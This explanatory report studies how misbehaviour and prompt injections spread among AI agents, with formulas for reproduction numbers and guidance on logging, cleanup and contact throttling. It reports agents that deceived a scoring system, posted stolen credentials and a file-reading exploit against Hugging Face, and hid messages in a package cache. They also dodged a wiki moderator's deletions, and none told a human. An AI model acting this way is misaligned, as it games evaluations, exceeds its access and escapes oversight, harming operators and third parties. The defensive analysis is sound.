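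Wijk and colleagues established a good deal about how the agents used it:

- They pooled methods for cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret code that each task required as proof of success. They mistakenly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, so they set out to deceive that system.
- They divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments and at times accounted for about a tenth of all those on the board.
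- They used it as a file store. The agents split files into fragments, and more than 5,000 files passed through the board in this way.
- They used it to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scoring system. One agent posted stolen credentials on July 10. The next day another posted a working copy of a method for reading files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack.

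More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began soon joined it. The overall proportion was lower, at 700 of 1,200, probably because many of the 1,200 were no longer active by then. The agents shared a goal and may have arrived at the attack independently, so neither figure is a transmission probability.

A count of new recipients would have missed almost all of this, because every agent already used Artifactory. Posting required only the permissions agents needed to install packages. About 39% of the messages named a particular agent, but those went into the same cache, where any other agent could read them.

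Messages on the board also outlasted the agents that wrote them. The agent that started the board used it about ten hours later to pass its notes to a successor. Other agents left scripts that posted information about the scoring process after the agents had finished. Technical faults occasionally reset an agent's container and returned its memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Some agents began saving backup notes on the board so they could recover after a reset. Resetting an infected agent would have achieved little if it could read its old instructions again minutes later.

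Erasing the messages didn't solve the problem either. Agents had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory before July, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of Artifactory on July 6, which erased the old messages. The first new test runs in the investigators' data began on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating through the repository again, because they could still write where other agents would read.

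### The wiki

OpenAI agents had already used a public website in a similar way. Fortune reports that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective traced the activity to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24. In June they began addressing one another, pooling answers and sharing ways around restrictions.

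The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct agent names, but the agents chose these names themselves, so the number of agents is uncertain. AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* notes that OpenAI disputed the description of the activity as hacking.

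According to Willison's timeline, the agents noticed on June 19 that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, so that these would be deleted last. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a final burst in early July. The moderator's deletions alone were probably not enough to stop it, because the agents could copy the content to new pages faster than one person could delete them.

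### What to log and limit

For a store, the log should describe items as well as agents. Four records cover most of what an operator needs.

| Record | What it is for | Limit it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of the text, including earlier copies | Finding items that have had a long time to spread | Archive or recheck an item after a set number of days |
| Distinct readers | Estimating exposures per item | Pause an item after a set number of readers until someone checks it |
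| First-time authors | Finding text from sources new to the store or the reader | Hold the item, or show it to fewer readers at first |
| What each reader wrote afterward | Finding copies and retellings | Remove related items together |

**Item age** should be counted from when the text first appeared, not from when the current file was created. Each ZZZ page on the wiki was a new page with old content. If a copy's age restarts at zero, an infection can survive any age-based archiving rule by moving to a new file. Matching text will catch exact copies, and records of what an agent read before it wrote will help identify altered ones.

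A limit on **distinct readers** is the most direct. In the folder example, each reader adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to R, so a pause after 25 readers holds R to 0.5. If testing can't rule out a transmission probability of 10%, each reader might add 0.05, and the pause has to come after 10 readers. An infected agent could get around the limit by writing several documents, so counting readers per author is also worthwhile. Templates and policies that everyone needs can be exempt once someone has checked them, but any edit should cancel the exemption.

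The items counted have to be whole messages or files. The relevant part of the Artifactory cache held about 1.2 million message entries, most of them fragments of files. The entries made up only about 70,000 messages and files, so a count of raw writes would have been about 17 times too high.

**First-time authors** are hard to identify when agents name themselves. On the Hugging Face board, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The store's software should record the account and session behind each write, whatever name the agent gives. Good records make tracing possible even at large scale. Using the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues' analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

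These records matter more because agents are unlikely to report a problem themselves. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Operators have to both delete the shared item and clean the agent that wrote it. Suppose an agent writes a document carrying the instruction, and the document will stay up for 20 days with 3 new readers a day. The operator finds and cleans the agent after two days. By then 6 agents have read the document, and 54 more will read it if it stays up. Cleaning the agent alone therefore leaves 90% of the expected infections still to come. Deleting only the document doesn't stop the spread either if the agent still has the instruction in its memory and will write it out again.

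A workable order is:

1. Block all agents from reading the item, and keep a copy for investigators where agents can't reach it.
2. List every agent that has read it, and pause writing by those that are infected.
3. Search what those agents wrote after reading it, and block copies and retellings too.
4. Delete the item from search indexes, retrieval databases, caches and backups. Each may hold its own copy after the original file has gone.
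5. Clean the infected agents, restart them and test them again before they regain access to the store.

If the store was never meant to carry messages, the operator also has to close the channel. For a package repository, the operator could give each run its own cache, or let agents download packages but not create anything that other runs can see.

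## Calculating a reproduction number and checking that it measures contagion

An operator with a contact log, a case definition and a measured transmission probability can calculate R by multiplying its components. Two other methods calculate it from actual infections. Using more than one method is worthwhile because missed cases distort each differently. All three assume that agents caught the behavior from one another. If the agents arrived at it separately, the calculations still give a result, but it isn't a reproduction number.

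### Three ways to calculate R

| Method | Data needed | Effect of missed cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the parts | Contacts per infected agent, transmission probability and time infectious | R usually comes out too low |
| Trace infections | Who infected whom, for agents that have had time to infect others | R comes out too low, or too far from 1, depending on how the tracer treats gaps |
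| Use the growth rate | Dates of cases, and the usual time between a case and the cases it causes | None if the operator finds a constant share of cases; R comes out too high if that share is rising |

Multiplying the parts is the only method that works before an outbreak. If testers recognize only 80% of the infections in their trials, the calculated R is 80% of its true value. Cleanup records cause a less obvious error, because they cover only the agents somebody found. Suppose operators clean 80 infected agents after an average of 5 days and never find another 20, which stay infectious for 30 days. The recorded average is 5 days, but the true average is 10, so the true R is twice the estimate.

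More trials make the estimates more precise, with diminishing returns. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a paper on mistakes that pass through teams of agents, compares estimates based on 5 to 150 measurements of each agent. The range of estimates was about a fifth as wide with 100 measurements as with 5, and only slightly narrower with 150.

A single transmission probability may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents adopt claims along an S-shaped curve, which is associated with what sociologists call complex contagion, where one exposure has little effect but several together have a large one. If one infected source persuades 1% of agents but four persuade 40%, trials with a single source will suggest that nothing can spread, even though a cluster of infected agents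 writing to the same folder could start an outbreak. Testers can check for this by measuring the infection rate after exposure to one, two and four different sources.

Tracing avoids that problem by working out who infected whom, counting how many others each agent infected, and averaging the counts. But averaging over every case in a finished outbreak always gives a value below 1, however fast the outbreak grew, because each infected agent except the first has one infector. An outbreak of 30 agents, for example, contains 29 infections and averages 0.97. *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoids this by calculating R separately for agents infected in the first 15 time steps and in steps 16 to 30. R was above 1 early on and fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. The average should also exclude agents infected near the end of the records, because they have had little time to infect anyone.

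Missed cases leave gaps in the tree. If the true R is 1.2 and the operator finds 75% of infected agents, each known case appears to infect only 0.9 others on average. When A infected B, B infected C and nobody found B, some tracers close the gap by crediting C to A. With the numbers above, this gives an R of 1.29, which is too high. But if the operator is equally likely to find any case, the estimate is farther from 1 than the true R and still on the same side of it. For instance, a true R of 0.8 comes out as 0.75 at the same 75% detection rate.

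The growth rate is the easiest to obtain because it requires only a dated list of cases. Missing some cases does not distort the growth rate if the share found stays steady, say at 30%, because known cases then double as often as all cases. But if a new detector raises that share from 30% to 60% in a week, the number of new cases found doubles even if the number of new infections has not changed.

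Converting growth into R also requires the time between a case and the cases it causes. If that time is always T and cases double every D days, then

R = 2^(T/D)

With a doubling time of 2 days and 3 days between cases, R is 2.8. If the time between cases instead varies widely around the same average, with many short gaps and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), then

R = 1 + 0.69 × T/D

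and the same data give 2.0. Shared stores produce very uneven gaps, because one agent may read a document within minutes and another three weeks later. An operator should therefore use the measured spread of times, not just the average.

### A formula that cannot give an answer below 1

Another formula needs only the share of agents that have taken up a behavior:

R = 1 / (1 − share)

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to mentions of 47 capabilities in 370,737 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. R was 2.33 for benign capabilities such as using GitHub, 3.53 for dual-use ones such as trading, and 1.26 for risky ones such as prompt injection.

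Any share above zero gives an R above 1, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula can't show whether something is dying out. The result also depends on which agents the share is calculated from. They counted only the 18,350 agents that had mentioned at least one of the capabilities. Counting all 46,872 agents lowers the range of R from 1.26–3.53 to 1.09–1.39.

The formula is sound for a model like the one for *Agent Smith*, where agents recover and can catch the infection again. In such a model, it relates R to the share of carriers once that share has settled, so an R of 4 corresponds to 75% carriers. But the Moltbook figure is the share of agents that had *ever* mentioned a capability, and that share can only rise.

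The study's claim that the spread resists suppression has the same weakness. Under the paper's stated rule, a 30% cut in transmission should reduce an R of 3.53 to 2.47. The paper reports 2.01, which comes from cutting the share of agents by 30% and applying the formula again. That method can't give an R below 1, however large the cut, whereas under the stated rule a 70% cut would reduce R for the risky capabilities to 0.38.

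Zerhoudi and colleagues checked these results against growth rates. Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours, and the two methods agreed if the time between cases was between 5 and 39 hours. This is weak confirmation because the range is so wide. With a doubling time of 12 hours, the second growth formula above gives an R of 1.3 if cases are 5 hours apart and 3.3 if they are 39 hours apart, so the check could have supported almost any value in the reported range.

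### Agents of different types

A single R hides differences between agents that read and write different amounts. The next-generation matrix keeps them apart by giving each type of agent its own row and column. In the version that Wu and colleagues propose, each entry is

new type-b cases per type-a case = (contacts from a to b per day / share of type a that recovers per day) × transmission probability from a to b

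R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases multiply per generation once the mix of types stops changing. With one type, this reduces to the simple formula for R.

Consider a network of workers, which do tasks, and coordinators, which assign them. Coordinators do not exchange content with one another.

| | Caused by one infected worker | Caused by one infected coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- |
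| New infected workers | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| New infected coordinators | 0.3 | 0 |

For two types, with a and d as the within-type entries and b and c as the between-type entries,

R = ½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

Here R = ½ × [0.2 + √(0.04 + 2.4)], or about 0.88, so an outbreak dies out. If each infected worker causes an average of 0.5 coordinator cases instead of 0.3, R rises to about 1.10 and the outbreak can grow. Asking workers to send fuller reports might be enough to cause this increase. R reaches 1 when the average is 0.4 coordinator cases per infected worker.

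A plain average would not show this. If a tenth of the agents are coordinators, the average agent in the second case causes 0.83 infections, which looks safe. That average is too low because coordinators make up more than a tenth of the infected agents.

Comparing one generation with the next can mislead too. In the first case, 100 infected workers cause 20 worker and 30 coordinator cases. Those 50 agents then cause 70 more, mainly because the coordinators infect so many workers. An operator who saw cases rise from 50 to 70 would estimate an R of 1.4, even though the outbreak is dying out. The next three generations have 44, 51 and 37 cases.

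When R is below 1, the matrix also gives the expected size of an outbreak, which Wu and colleagues' formula calculates by summing the cases over all generations. With the entries in the table, an outbreak that starts with a worker reaches 6.5 agents on average, including the first, and one that starts with a coordinator reaches 14.

Two types of agent that infect each other can sustain an outbreak that neither type could sustain alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with networked agents and more isolated tool agents. On average, a networked agent causes 0.75 networked and 0.40 isolated cases, and an isolated agent causes 0.55 networked and 0.45 isolated cases. Each type causes fewer than one case within its own type, but R is 1.092. The paper describes these values as synthetic, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't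 estimate R for any real system. Its matrix lists sources in rows, while Wu and colleagues list them in columns. R is the same either way, but anyone copying entries from one layout to the other has to swap the rows and columns.

### Why a few hubs can decide the outcome

Coordinators matter in the example because they both catch and pass on a lot. The effect is stronger in networks with a few very busy agents. Imagine 100 agents, of which 95 make 4 contacts each while infectious and five hubs make 80 each, with a transmission probability of 5%. The average agent makes 7.8 contacts, which suggests an R of 0.39. But if busy agents also receive more contacts in the same proportion, just over half of all contacts reach the five hubs, and

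R = transmission probability × average of squared contacts / average contacts = 0.05 × 335.2 / 7.8 = 2.15

If the five hubs were immune, R would be below 0.2. An auditor who measured 20 agents chosen at random would have a 32% chance of missing all the hubs, and in that case would probably conclude that the network was safe. It makes more sense to measure all the busiest agents and sample the rest.

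An agent must both read and send messages to add to R. The notification agent described earlier sends many messages but reads nothing, so it adds nothing to R, though it could do a lot of damage if an attacker infected it directly.

The transmission rate needed for an outbreak falls toward zero in the most uneven networks, where a few members have vastly more connections than the rest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares, cites this result from research on computer viruses. In a finite network of agents, the threshold stays above zero, but it may be so low that better models alone can't bring the transmission rate below it.

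*Share-Borne AI Virus* found this unevenness in its simulations. Among agents infected by step 30, 43% infected no other agents, and the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. The biggest spreaders were the most-read agents in their runs. In one run, 20 of the 23 infected agents belonged to the lineage of a single starting agent.

The study measures unevenness with a dispersion parameter. A value below 1 means that most cases cause few or no infections and a few cause many. With an R of 2 and a dispersion of 0.5, a case has a 45% chance of infecting nobody. If infections occurred independently at the same average rate, the chance would be 14%. Uneven spread therefore produces both occasional large outbreaks and more false alarms, in which an injection infects an agent but doesn't spread further.

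Uneven spread also makes R harder to estimate by tracing. With a true R of 1.2 and a dispersion of 0.5, 20 traced cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.1. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 takes about 400 cases, more than most operators will have.

### Counting a store as a type

A shared store can have its own row and column in the matrix. In the earlier folder example, where R was 0.6, each infected agent writes an average of 0.5 documents that carry the infection, and each of those documents infects an average of 1.2 agents. If documents count as a second type, the matrix has entries of 0.5 and 1.2 and zeros elsewhere, and R is √(0.5 × 1.2), or about 0.77.

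The outbreak is the same, but a full cycle from agent to agent now counts as two steps, one to a document and one from it. Cases multiply by an average of 0.77 per step, so over a full cycle they multiply by 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6, as before. Both versions of the number cross 1 at the same point, so either one can be used to tell whether an outbreak will grow.

Values from the two versions aren't directly comparable, however, so a security team that reports 0.6 one month and 0.77 the next may only have changed its method. Counting documents is still useful when agents also infect one another directly, because it shows how the routes combine. If each infected agent also causes an average of 0.3 cases through messages, R is 0.9 when counting only agents and about 0.94 when counting documents too.

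### How AgentWorm arrived at an R of 21 to 32

The largest published values of R for agents come from a projection in *AgentWorm*, for a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Its trials measured how often one infected agent infected another. The other two inputs are assumptions. Each infected agent meets five others per interaction cycle, and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. The formula is

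R = ln(1 + contacts × success rate) / −ln(1 − share cleaned)

The logarithms turn changes per cycle into continuous rates. At the overall success rate of 63%, an infected agent causes 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 new cases per cycle. The numerator is ln(4.15), or 1.42, and the denominator is −ln(0.95), or 0.051, so R is about 28. The table gives R for other inputs.

| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Cleaned per cycle | R |
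| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 5% | 21 |
| 5 | 63% (all models) | 5% | 28 |
| 5 | 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 5% | 32 |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0.7 |

R is 50% higher for the least resistant model than for the most resistant, but raising cleanup from 5% to 50% divides R by more than 13. The result therefore depends much more on the assumed values than on the measured resistance. With five contacts and 5% cleanup, R would fall to 1 only if a model resisted about 99% of attempts, so these assumptions would have produced a large R for almost any model.

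*AgentWorm* does include a 50% cleanup rate, and reports that between 37% and 58% of agents would still be infected at any time. It concludes that more frequent cleanup can't prevent widespread infection on its own. That holds for the cleanup rates it tried with two or more contacts, but its graph for one contact shows the outbreak dying out at 50%. With five contacts, its formula implies that cleaning 76% of infected agents per cycle would bring R to 1. That would be very hard if a cycle lasts an hour, but may be manageable if it lasts a week.

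R also depends on the formula used. Multiplying 3.15 cases per cycle by an average of 20 cycles before cleanup gives an R of 63, not 28. With one contact and 50% cleanup, the product is 1.26 and the *AgentWorm* formula gives 0.7, so only the first implies a growing outbreak. The results differ because the *AgentWorm* formula allows cleanup to reach agents infected earlier in the same cycle, while the product gives each new case at least one full cycle to infect others. An operator has to know which is true of the network. The paper's graphs also use the label R for the number of new cases per cycle, which is 2.0 to 4.2.

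The measured success rate of 63% isn't quite the right input either, because it allows up to three attempts per target. At the first-attempt rate of about 46%, R is 23 with 5% cleanup and 1.7 with 50% cleanup. But the 63% leaves out carriers without symptoms, and counting them would raise R.

Wu and colleagues decline to calculate R from their benchmark. They say that measuring contact rates, recovery rates and R requires experiments on a running group of agents, and that R is something to estimate in each deployment. Repeated contacts, permission checks and limited capacity can all shift the threshold, as can the choice of model. In the simulated crowds of *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), alarm spread from one agent and settled at a steady level, but it did not keep spreading when the agents ran on a model that responded less to their assigned personalities.

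Wu and colleagues' position is sounder. A projection can still be useful if it doesn't assume a value for the unmeasured quantity. Wang and Saxena, for example, use published injection success rates to calculate how many readers each message needs for R to pass 1. The number is 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed 10.7% of injections in a test called LivePI, and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed 29.6%. Wang and Saxena treat these rates as upper limits, because an agent that follows an injection may not pass it on.

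They also calculate the chance that one infected agent starts an outbreak that never dies out. With Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 readers, R is 1.07 and the chance is only 14%. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. An operator can learn more by comparing these reader counts with the network's own logs than from an R based on someone else's guess of five contacts.

### Contagion or a common cause

When it starts to rain, people on a street open their umbrellas within about a minute. A chart of open umbrellas would look like a very fast epidemic, although each person was responding to the rain and not to the other people.

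Researchers who study social contagion have long struggled with less obvious versions of this problem. When friends take up smoking one after another, one may have influenced the next, they may have become friends because they were already alike (which sociologists call homophily), or they may share surroundings, such as a school where cigarettes are easy to get. Smokers would cluster among friends in all three cases. Researchers usually can't tell the cases apart from records of who knows whom and who smokes, because the traits that led people to become friends may also have led them to smoke.

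The problem is worse with agents because a thousand of them may run the same model with the same instructions, which makes them more alike than any group of friends. Even different models often make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agents that face the same impossible task may therefore find the same way to cheat without communicating, which could explain part of the attack on Hugging Face.

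Wang and Saxena's experiment includes an unusually clear case of a common cause. They showed three models a fake headline about a fraud investigation and asked each what it would do with shares it held. DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. They then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that followed these measured decisions. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run.

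The Luna agents made their sales within about four minutes of the headline because each of them had read it. Luna never sold because of a price change alone, so the agents had no effect on one another's decisions, and their R was zero. A growth-based estimate would still give a very large R.

### Testing for contagion

Timing is the easiest test to run because it needs only logs. An agent that showed the behavior before reading the content that carries it did not catch it from that content. In a shuffle test, which extends this check, the analyst keeps the agents and their groups fixed, randomly reassigns the dates many times, and checks whether the real sequence looks more like spread than the shuffled ones do.

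Zerhoudi and colleagues shuffled the Moltbook dates 1,000 times. The timing of benign and dual-use mentions was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 and p < 0.001). The timing of risky mentions was compatible with chance (p = 0.993), so the timing data don't support the R of 1.26 for risky capabilities. Passing the test doesn't prove contagion, because a popular new tool or a news story would also make mentions cluster in time. The researchers also say they can't fully rule out that agents with similar instructions acted independently.

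A tester can address that problem by randomizing exposure. In an isolated copy of the network, the tester picks half of the agents at random and lets them read what other agents have written. The other half get the same tasks and documents with other agents' contributions removed. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should behave alike apart from any effect of reading other agents' writing.

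Say that 80 of 200 exposed agents take a forbidden shortcut, and so do 60 of 200 unexposed ones. The shortcut rate after exposure is 40%, but 30% would have found it anyway. The transmission probability is

(exposed rate − unexposed rate) / (1 − unexposed rate) = (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 14%

If each infected agent reaches eight others, the uncorrected 40% gives an R of 3.2 and the corrected rate gives 1.1. The corrected figure is still rough, because with groups of 200 the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points. The groups must also have no contact with each other. If exposed agents can write to unexposed ones, infection raises the rate in both groups and the gap shrinks.

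Nobody should leave a dangerous item on a live network for an experiment. But when a block takes hours to reach every agent, the operator can randomize the order in which agents receive it. The agents still waiting then form a fair comparison group, at no extra risk.

Operators can also test for contagion by removing the channel through which agents read one another's output. If new cases then stop, contagion is the likely explanation, but if they continue at the same rate, the cause is probably in the tasks, the model or some other shared input. The operator should remove only what the agents wrote and keep the task files, because removing both would stop new cases whichever was the source. A comparison group that keeps the channel is valuable here too, since an outbreak also slows when it runs out of uninfected agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose removing posts on Moltbook and tracking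 the effects as a next step.

If none of this is possible, an operator can run fresh agents with the same model and tasks but no access to the channel. Their rate of misbehavior is the background rate in the formula above. Estimating it takes many runs, because even a background rate of a few percent produces enough misbehavior to be mistaken for contagion when thousands of agents are working.

The measuring procedure can also create apparent contagion. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how far one agent's preferences as an evaluator carried over to another. All six coefficients were positive, averaging between 0.14 and 0.30, but each came from only two runs. To see how much of this could be noise, the researchers repeated the procedure with coin flips in place of the models' judgments. Coin flips have no preferences to pass on, so any coefficient they produce comes from the procedure.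 An operator can do a similar check by running the tracing software on logs from before the injection existed, since any infections it finds there are false.

### Harm that spreads through uninfected agents

The tests above may detect influence between agents even when none of them is infected. Wang and Saxena call this propagation without compromise. For example, one agent sells shares, the price falls, and other agents see the lower price and sell for sensible reasons of their own, though none of them has followed an injected instruction.

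The study identifies six channels through which one agent can affect others, and examines whether each one spreads harm only through receivers that the attack has compromised. The table's last column, which is not from the study, shows how each channel fits into a calculation of R.

| Channel | Example | Needs a compromised receiver? | Include in R? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared inputs | Many agents read one fake headline | No | No, unless an infected agent wrote the item |
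| Shared models | The same attack works on every agent that runs the model | No | No |
| Messages between agents | Each receiver follows an instruction and repeats it | Yes | Yes |
| Shared environment | One agent's sale lowers a price that others read | No | Only in a separate R for the effect |
| Shared memory and tools | Later sessions load a tampered note | Yes | Yes |
| Human relays | Someone copies an invented citation into a court filing | No | Only in a separate R for the effect |

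The study's table marks four channels as needing no compromised receiver, as shown here, but its text gives the number as only two. The table seems more reliable, because the study's examples include lawyers who repeat an invented citation in good faith.

A separate R for the effect might count how many further sales one sale causes. In the simulated market, a large sale by an outside trader lowered the price by 2.6% without AI agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell when a falling price put them at a loss, the same sale lowered it by 6.7%. With 400 Luna agents, the fall was still 2.6%. An audit that looked only for injected instructions would have found no problem in either group. Resetting the DeepSeek agents would not have helped, because they would have sold again the next time the price fell.

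## Limiting new contacts without blocking agents that contact many others

Once tests point to contagion, an operator can try to slow it by limiting how many new contacts each agent makes, as the Hewlett-Packard throttle did for computers. This is difficult mainly because some agents contact many others as part of their job. A limited search found no published test of a new-contact throttle on AI agents, so the agent settings below are only illustrative. The closest evidence is from throttles for email and chat, which count messages to people rather than connections to machines.

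### Throttles for email and chat

Williamson adapted the throttle to email in 2003. An email virus sends messages to different addresses much faster than a person does, so he analyzed normal email use, based a limit on it and tested the program with real viruses. He reports that it quickly slowed and stopped viral mail without affecting normal traffic. A later program, vthrottle, brought the idea to the Sendmail mail server. According to the software site OSDN, it tells senders who exceed the limit to try again later, and administrators can keep a list of exempt senders.

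Throttling looked harder to apply to chat, and *On Instant Messaging Worms, Analysis and Countermeasures* (Mannan and van Oorschot, 2005) describes a disagreement about whether it would work. A simulation by the security company Symantec suggested that a chat worm could infect 500,000 machines in about 30 seconds, even if each user had only three unique contacts. Symantec's researchers thought throttling was unlikely to help. Williamson and Parry disagreed after studying a chat server at Hewlett-Packard, using the contact lists of 710 employees and 39,740 messages from 223 senders over 72 days.

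The chat throttle keeps a working set of recent contacts for each user. In the version its designers preferred, a message to anyone else still goes out immediately, but the throttle adds an entry to a queue, which it empties at a fixed rate. If the queue grows too long, the server blocks messages to new contacts until the user confirms that they are genuine. With a working set of five, most users had fewer than 10% of their messages queued. Williamson and Parry suggested removing one entry a day to hold back a worm, although one a minute would have been more convenient for users. In SC Media's *IM security*, Williamson describes a sample setting that allows two new contacts a day, with looser settings for the few users it blocks.

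The throttle worked best on users with the longest contact lists, blocking them after the fewest messages. People chat regularly with only a small group, however long their list is, so a worm that messages everyone on a long list soon stands out.

Mannan and van Oorschot doubted that the results would apply elsewhere, because the Hewlett-Packard senders averaged fewer than 2.5 messages a day, while users of a public chat service they studied averaged 334. They also noted that the throttle did not deal with group chats, that a worm might confirm its own messages, and that a worm could wait and watch a user's conversations to learn who was in the working set. These problems are likely to be worse with agents, because many agents work in group channels and an agent's message history already lists its regular correspondents.

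Their own proposal was to throttle only file transfers and messages containing links. Users of the public service sent one file for every 181 text messages, so limiting files would rarely have inconvenienced anyone. The proposal doesn't suit agents as well, because plain text can carry a prompt injection. But an operator could exempt messages that can't contain instructions, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list.

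### When wide contact is part of the job

No single limit on new contacts suits both an agent that contacts many others and one that contacts few. Suppose a coordinator briefs 40 new agents in a minute, while a worker meets two new parties a day. A limit of one new contact a minute delays the coordinator's last briefing by about 40 minutes, yet allows the worker 1,440 new contacts a day, 720 times its usual number. A limit of four a day still leaves the worker room to spare, but the coordinator would need ten days to brief everyone.

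Fan-out also differs between systems. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulates a laboratory in which a manager agent works with six others, so it can't have more than six recipients inside the lab. On the message board that agents improvised before the Hugging Face attack, one agent sent hundreds of assignments. An operator therefore needs fan-out figures for each role from the network's own logs.

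Email administrators also have to limit mass mailings without blocking legitimate ones. Cisco says the hourly recipient limit in its email security appliance slows mass mailings whether they are legitimate, accidental or malicious. The University of Ottawa's *Email throttling* tells staff to plan large mailings around its caps and to consider an outside provider for newsletters. In its examples, writing to 723 individual addresses counts as 723 recipients, but writing to two distribution lists counts as two. Counting each list as one recipient makes the cap less disruptive, but on an agent network it would let an infected agent reach hundreds of others while using only one contact from its limit.

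A better solution for a coordinator is a **roster**, a list of the agents it is supposed to brief. The operator adds these agents to the coordinator's working set, so only contacts outside the set count as new. The coordinator can then brief them without delay, even with a low limit on new contacts.

But a roster also lets an infected coordinator reach all 40 agents without delay, and coordinators are the kind of agent most likely to sustain an outbreak. The chat throttle could restrain its busiest users because they seldom wrote to everyone they knew, whereas a coordinator routinely contacts every agent it works with.

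Staging the briefings restores some protection. The coordinator briefs four agents first, and briefs the other 36 only if none of the four shows the injected behavior. If each reader has a 30% chance of infection, staging cuts the average number of infections from 12 to 3.8, provided that the check recognizes every infected agent. At a 5% chance, the average falls only from 2 to 1.7, because usually none of the first four is infected and the other 36 get the message anyway. Staging is therefore much better at containing highly infectious content than content that barely sustains its spread.

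For announcements, an operator can avoid free text. A separate service can send a message that a person has approved, with the agent filling in only fields such as a date or an order number. An infected agent could still send customers the wrong date, but it could not add instructions to the message.

### Setting up the throttle

The following procedure rebuilds the throttle for agents.

1. Choose the novelty rule. Count outgoing contacts by recipient, replacing each group address with its members, and log incoming contacts by author separately.
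2. Record several weeks of normal traffic for each role, including busy periods such as the end of a quarter. The operator's software should assign the roles, because an infected agent could otherwise claim the one with the largest budget.
3. Run the recorded traffic through a simulated throttle, as the Hewlett-Packard group did. Find the smallest working set and budget that delay an acceptable share of messages.
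4. Compare that budget with the highest one that keeps R below 1. The formula for this is below.
5. Run the throttle for a few weeks without delaying anything, and log what it would have delayed.
6. Switch on the queue. Tell the agent that its message is waiting, so that it has less reason to resend the message or try another route, and remove duplicates.
7. Set the queue length that leads to a review, and decide what evidence justifies isolating an agent.

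The budget in step 4 depends on how much spread the throttle can't affect:

highest budget = (1 − R through familiar contacts and stores) / (transmission probability × time infectious)

Suppose familiar contacts and shared stores account for an R of 0.4, and an infected agent stays infectious for five days. With a transmission probability of 1%, the highest budget is 0.6 / (0.01 × 5) = 12 new contacts a day. With a probability of 3%, it is 4 a day.

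Suppose the logs record a worker making two new contacts on a typical day and six on its busiest day in a hundred. At 1%, a budget of six a day is well below the maximum and gives a total R of 0.7. At 3%, the maximum of four would delay legitimate messages on busy days. A throttle therefore disrupts legitimate work less when the models already resist most injections. If familiar contacts and stores alone give an R of 1 or more, no limit on new contacts can bring the total below 1.

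The table gives possible settings for four roles.

| Role | Typical new recipients | Passes without delay | Budget for other recipients | Queue that leads to a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | 2 a day | 10 most recent contacts | 6 a day | 5 messages |
| Coordinator | 40 in a minute | Roster, with staged briefings | 6 a day | 5 messages |
| Research agent | None, but 50 new sources a day | Its manager | 1 a day | 2 messages |
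| Notification agent | 1,000 a day | Approved messages with fixed fields | None for free text | 1 message |

If an infected worker tries to contact 100 new agents in an hour, the first six messages go out, the next five fill the queue, and the 11th triggers a review. But an infected worker that contacts exactly six new agents a day never fills the queue and reaches 30 in five days. Determining whether that is acceptable requires calculating R.

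Limiting the research agent's new sources would stop it doing its job, but it needs to message almost no new recipients, so the limit on new recipients can be very low.

An operator also has to choose whether to hold a message or, as the preferred chat throttle did, let it leave and count it. Letting the first few messages leave avoids delay but allows an infection to reach a few contacts. This may be reasonable for agents that read only internal records, but holding messages is safer for agents that read email or web pages from strangers.

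#### Reviewing a full queue

The agent should not be able to approve its own queued messages, since an injection could make it do so. Using a second agent as the reviewer is also risky, because reading the messages exposes it to any injection they contain. If there are too many messages for people to review, the reviewing agent should have no memory or tools, and should be able to send other agents only a verdict from a fixed set.

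During a review, the throttle can hold messages to new contacts and let messages to familiar ones through. That limits the damage from a false alarm, but a compromised agent can still reply to known correspondents. Isolation, which also blocks replies and writing to shared stores, needs stronger evidence, such as the same unexplained instruction in several queued messages or a failed behavior test. Anyone who isolates an agent should keep its queue for investigators and make sure cleaning the agent doesn't release the queued messages.

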